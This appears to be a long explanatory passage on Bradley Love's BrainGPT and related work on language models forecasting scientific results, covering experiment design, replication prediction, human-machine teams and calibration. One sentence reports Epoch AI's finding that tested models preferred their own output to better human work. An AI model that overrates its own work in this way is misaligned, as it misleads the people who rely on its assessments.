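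In his introduction for Every, the host, Dan Shipper, imagines a person who craves greasy food. A hormone specialist blames cortisol, a gut specialist blames bacteria and a therapist blames seasonal depression, while the truth is more complicated than any of these. In another Every essay, *Against Explanations*, Shipper goes further than Love has in his published statements, arguing that AI can already make progress where science hasn't and that "we can find the explanations later".

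Love's views are clearer in his work on cell types. Neuroscientists have found "place cells", which fire when an animal is in a particular spot, and "head direction cells", which fire when it faces a particular way. In January 2024, Love announced a paper on such cells with Luo and Rob Mok, and asked on Bluesky, "are we fooling ourselves?" In the abstract, they argue that these intuitive categories can mislead, and that they "arise in any complex network". If so, finding a place cell in the brain reveals little about how the brain navigates. They would like to see such categories "relegated to history".

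In a 2021 blog post on persuasion, Love argued that jurors choose the more coherent story rather than weighing all the evidence, and that a story can be more convincing when it leaves out some of the supporting evidence. He was writing about courts and politics, but scientists reading a tidy paper can presumably be swayed in the same way.

Zador uses one of the same examples to make nearly the opposite point. He cites the ring attractor, a model that reduces the behaviour of head direction cells to a single equation, as a triumph of compression. He and Love are not replying to each other, and both may be right. The name "head direction cell" mostly describes when a cell fires, and Love has good reason to doubt that such a description is a discovery about how the brain works. But the ring attractor also explained, as Zador notes, how animals use their own movements to keep track of where they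 are. A simple explanation that accounts for something beyond the data it was built on deserves some trust, however complex the brain is.

Chirimuuta's view of understanding also leaves room for simple explanations, because it holds that understanding often comes from idealisations that are not literally true. A model that ignores most of a neuron's behaviour can still help a scientist think about the neuron. Given the complexity that Love wants scientists to respect, such models can be expected to be wrong in detail, but that isn't a reason to give them up.

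### From forecasts to explanations

If a neural network predicts well and nobody knows how, one option is to study the network. In *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025), Thomas Serre and Ellie Pavlick of Brown University discuss whether large pretrained models will transform brain science. They are optimistic about the training method behind LLMs, but The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience, Brown researchers say* (2026) reports that scientists will first need to better understand the mechanisms inside the models. Zador describes one attempt, in which researchers took a transformer trained on recordings of neurons and trained a second network to find features in it that people could interpret. He finds it ironic that scientists "now need scientific models of our scientific models".

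Neuroscientists still disagree about whether models that predict brain activity will also help to explain the brain. Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated this in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in November 2026, along with whether an explanation has to include the body. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams, including ones at Meta and Stanford, have released or started building such models this year, and that the investments run to tens of millions of dollars.

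These projects start from recordings of the brain, so a scientist who worked out how one of the models makes its predictions might learn how the brain does something. The same effort with BrainGPT would first reveal how neuroscience papers relate to each other. Luo and colleagues suggest investigating its predictions by changing what it learns from, for instance by adding psychology papers or giving more weight to recent or highly cited work, and seeing whether its BrainBench score changes. The method could also help with a single forecast. If leaving out the studies of rats reversed a prediction about the human hippocampus, scientists would know where the prediction came from and which studies to read before trying to explain it.

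## How would machine forecasts change experiments and the work of scientists?

Scientists could use BrainGPT's forecasts before anyone explains them. In the touchNEUROLOGY interview, Love suggested tools that would help scientists adjust a study's design to make it as powerful and efficient as possible and give it the best chance of showing the result they expect. Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect a real effect. He also thought such tools could estimate whether a finding would replicate, which would be much cheaper than repeating the study.

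Luo gave the most concrete version of the idea. He told Times Higher Education that researchers would enter a proposed design and the findings they expect, and the AI would return the likelihood of various outcomes. In Technology Networks' *How AI Tools Are Shaping the Future of Neuroscience*, he said that scientists would ideally test every hypothesis but lack the time and money, so forecasts could help them choose which to test. He still called direct experimental evidence irreplaceable.

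### Choosing between two designs

Researchers may learn more from a design that is less likely to produce the expected result. In an invented example, a researcher knows that people remember more after a nap and wants to find out why. Sleep might strengthen new memories, or it might only protect them from the distractions of being awake. She considers the two explanations equally likely and can run only one study. Design A compares nappers with people who spend the same time on a busy computer task. Design B compares nappers with people who rest awake in a dark, quiet room. The forecasting tool gives nappers a 90% chance of remembering more in design A and a 50% chance in design B.

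If she just wants a positive result, she will pick A. But both explanations predict that result, so it would leave her where she started. She therefore asks for a forecast of design B under each explanation. The tool gives nappers an 80% chance of doing better if sleep strengthens memories, and a 20% chance if it only shields them. If the nappers then do better, Bayes' rule puts the probability of the strengthening explanation at

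(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

Design B would therefore move her from 50% to 80% if the nappers did better, or down to 20% if they did no better. Design A would leave her at 50%, because nappers have a 90% chance of doing better under either explanation.

She also has to decide how many people to recruit. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual significance threshold, she needs roughly 16/d² people per group, where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. If the tool forecasts a d of 0.5, she will recruit 64 per group. If the true effect is half that size, she needs about 250 per group, and her study will miss the effect around 70% of the time.

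BrainGPT can't do this yet. It ranks outcomes that somebody else has written, and the gap between two perplexities is not a probability. To convert it into one, someone would have to check how often BrainGPT chose correctly at each gap size.

Newer systems come closer. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) combines LLMs that propose rival mathematical models with a statistical method for designing experiments that tell them apart. In its example, a substance may compete with the molecule an enzyme acts on, or it may attach elsewhere on the enzyme. Models of these two possibilities can fit the first measurements equally well, but they predict different reaction rates once the scientist adds a large amount of the molecule the enzyme acts on. This is the reasoning behind design B.

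Economists can already get useful forecasts of effect size. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave LLMs the plans that researchers had registered for their studies, which is close to what Luo had in mind. She then compared the forecasts with results released after the models' training cutoffs. Across 862 forecasts from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. Forecasts were also more accurate for studies with longer plans.

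The errors can skew too high or too low, though. In *Large language models can predict results social science experiments*, GPT-4 simulated the participants in 70 survey experiments. Its predictions were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, but they systematically overstated the effects, so a researcher who relied on them would recruit too few people. In machine learning, Bansal and colleagues found that every model underestimated large changes.

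Such errors matter less to someone who only needs to choose among many ideas. Bansal and colleagues estimate that, on average, the idea Claude Opus 5.5 ranked highest would bring roughly 70% of the gain of the best available idea, while a random pick would bring none. But this is an average, and the model's forecasts were much more accurate for some tasks than for others. Its R² was 0.94 for a task on classifying toxic comments and 0.39 for one on identifying dog breeds.

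### Will a finding replicate?

To judge whether a finding would replicate, Love proposed giving a model the study's methods and several possible results, and asking which result is most likely. But a model that scores familiar patterns higher will give low scores to both false findings and true findings that break those patterns.

Attempts to predict replication by machine have had mixed results. Zimmer (2026) reported in The New York Times on SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA in which hundreds of scientists sought a faster way to judge new research. The teams built AI systems to predict which studies would hold up. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* describes three AI systems that learned to predict experts' opinions of whether claims would replicate. The systems matched the spread of those opinions modestly well, but they could not tell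 replicable claims from the rest.

A public contest went somewhat better. According to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting replicability challenge round 3 results*, ten teams submitted forecasts for 132 claims from the social and behavioural sciences in the first round. The organisers used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the claim replicated, 0 if not). Answering 50% every time gives a score of 0.25, and no team beat that in the first round. In the second round, which had 130 claims, all 15 teams beat it with their best model.

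In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) used LLMs to simulate participants and checked whether the simulated answers supported each study's original finding. The results were promising for some models, but the test covered only 14 studies.

LLMs may be more useful at present for checking analyses. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) had an LLM reanalyse the original data of 180 published studies. Among the 169 that gave a usable estimate, the LLM reached the original conclusion in 80% but closely matched the effect size in only 24%. Reanalysis can catch a fragile result, but it can't show whether the result would hold in new data.

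### Why Love thinks people remain useful

In the interview, Love himself asked, if the models are better, "why don't we use them and just forget about people?" He answered that people and models make very different mistakes, and that both are more often right when they are more confident.

To test this, Luo and colleagues sorted each model's choices by the gap in perplexity. For all the models, accuracy rose with the gap. The experts' accuracy also rose with their confidence. On the cases GPT-4 created, the experts were right 63.2% of the time when they rated their confidence in the bottom third of the scale, 66.5% in the middle third and 81.9% in the top third.

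Luo and colleagues also compared which abstracts people and models found difficult. The average correlation in difficulty was 0.75 between two models but only 0.15 between a model and the human experts. Noise in the human scores explains some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024) used these differences to build teams that combine human and machine judgments. Love is the last of the four authors, and *Patterns* published the paper in 2025.

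1. Each teammate chooses an abstract and gives a confidence. A person uses a slider, and a model's confidence is its perplexity gap.
2. Each judgement becomes a number x. Its size is the confidence, and its sign shows the choice, for example plus for the first abstract and minus for the second.
3. A logistic regression combines the numbers into a probability p that the first abstract is the real one:

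p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β_H · x_H + β_M · x_M)))

Here H is the human, M is the machine and the βs are weights, with β₀ correcting for any overall lean towards one option. Each extra teammate adds another term.

4. The researchers fit the weights to cases with known answers, so that teammates with more informative judgements count for more. They test the team on an abstract they left out of the fitting, and repeat this for all 100 abstracts.

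In a made-up example, the person's weight is 0.02, the model's is 4, and β₀ is zero. A person who rates their confidence in the first abstract at 80 out of 100 contributes +1.6, and a model that prefers the second by a perplexity gap of 0.3 contributes −1.2. The total of 0.4 gives p ≈ 0.60, so the team chooses the first abstract, as the person did. If the person's confidence were only 40, the total would be −0.4 and the team would choose the second, as the model did. A weaker teammate can therefore help by overruling a stronger one when the stronger one is unsure.

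Yáñez and colleagues tested all 15 combinations of one human and three Llama 2 chat models. Adding the human improved every machine-only team, and the combined teams beat either teammate alone. The researchers plot the accuracies and report the overall improvement as a test statistic (t = 8.24, p < 0.0001), which shows that the improvement was consistent but not how large it was in percentage points. The statistic also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the teams shared members and judged the same abstracts. When the researchers gave every judgement equal confidence, teams with a human no longer reliably beat those without one.

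Yáñez and colleagues deliberately narrowed the gap between models and people by choosing models that were not the best on BrainBench and using the GPT-4 cases, where the models' lead was smaller. They explain that a human may have nothing to add to a vastly superior teammate, and concede that this may become more common as LLMs improve. So the experiment is good evidence that people could help the models of 2023, but weak evidence that they can help those of late 2026.

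Similar evidence comes from medicine. Science of Intelligence's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a 2025 study in which groups combining people and AI diagnosed written cases most accurately.

### Is calibration enough of a safeguard?

A scientist who knows when a model is likely to be wrong can ignore it in those cases. On BrainBench the perplexity gap provides that information, but it isn't available for most commercial models, so users have to prompt the model to rate its confidence. When Sehwag and colleagues did this for predictions in physics, biology and chemistry, the models were right about 20% of the time whatever confidence level they gave. Human experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on questions they considered impossible to answer without running the experiment to about 80% on those they considered most answerable.

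The experts' ratings also predicted the models' performance better than the models' own ratings did. This suggests that people could also decide which questions to give the models.

Stated confidence can be useful, though. Vivalt asked newer models for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time, and the ranges came close to doing so. They were also wider for effects that proved harder to predict. Her study covered a different subject from Sehwag and colleagues' and used different models, so it is hard to say which difference explains the better calibration.

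Luo and colleagues warn that scientists may not pursue a study when their prediction runs counter to an LLM's. Dropping the study will sometimes be sensible, but in other cases the disagreement may point to a gap or an error in the literature, and the study could be a breakthrough. Even perfect calibration would not remove this risk. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives each of 100 unusual hypotheses a 5% chance of being true. Scientists who abandon them all would be right to drop about 95, but they would also miss about five discoveries, which they couldn't identify from the forecasts.

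Luo and colleagues also note the converse risk, that people dismiss a result as merely incremental when it was forecast with confidence. Vivalt draws a similar lesson from her own results, asking what economists gain from research that "only modestly overturns priors" and whether they should pursue more ambitious projects.

Together, the two attitudes could lead a funder to reject one proposal because the model predicts it will fail and another because the model predicts it will succeed. The remaining studies would be those with uncertain outcomes, which are often informative, as design B was. But the funder would exclude long shots, as well as the confirmations that doctors need before they rely on a treatment.

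Consulting several models may not help much. If their errors are as closely related as the 0.75 correlation on BrainBench suggests, laboratories using different models will tend to get the same advice and drop the same studies.

Research could narrow further if models also choose the ideas. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in November 2026, tested six recent models on tasks from the group's own work. No model met the group's standard for its employees on any task. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. Bansal and colleagues found no such bias when models forecast the results of their own machine-learning ideas, so the bias may depend on the task.

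These tests evaluate models, but over-reliance also depends on how scientists respond to the models. Luo told Technology Networks that scientists must keep their critical thinking and know when to challenge a prediction. This advice is reasonable but hard to follow when the model has a better record than the scientist, who can't see how it reached its prediction.

### Love on fast science

In February 2019, Love published a blog post titled "Fast food science is a shit sandwich". A reviewer had posted his negative review of a paper by Love's group online, and Love had felt obliged to reply publicly within an hour, though the project had taken years. He argued that instant commentary does not speed up science and that scientists need time to think, which can mean sitting silently with a problem for a couple of days, repeatedly over months. He suspected that scientists can have only two of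 speed, proper execution and innovation, and thought innovation was most often the one missing.

By 2024 he was building tools to speed up discovery. This is mostly consistent with the post, which was about hasty public judgement rather than slow experiments. He was also still worried about innovation, and commented in 2024 on how much of science is not truly new. A tool that saves a laboratory from a badly designed study could give its members more time to think.

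But a forecasting tool also produces an instant forecast for an idea that someone may have spent years developing. If reviewers and funders treat that forecast as a judgement of the idea's worth, they will recreate the problem Love complained about, though with more accurate criticism. The tools fit his 2019 view best when researchers use them privately to find where an idea departs from the literature, and then take the time to work out why.

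### His forecasts of November 2024

In the touchNEUROLOGY interview, Love told listeners to expect tools for predicting results and guiding experimental design "not years from now, but months from now". His group was working on a version that non-experts could use, and he thought someone else would soon offer one if his group did not.

Two years later, he looks right about the direction but too optimistic about the timing. Researchers can now give a study plan to a commercial model and get back a forecast with a range, as Vivalt did. Los Alamos National Laboratory, Love's current employer, describes in *Meet URSA* (2026) an open-source set of AI agents that propose hypotheses, plan experiments, run simulations and analyse the results. The announcement doesn't mention Love, and the early demonstrations were in physics simulations. Forecasts have been less dependable for laboratory science.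 In April 2026, Sehwag and colleagues judged the models they tested too inaccurate to guide experiments reliably.

Love also said he didn't think humans would be "doing these kinds of things alone" by November 2029, five years after he spoke, though he called it foolhardy to try to predict that far ahead. Epoch AI's results suggest that in late 2026 models still needed people for much research work.
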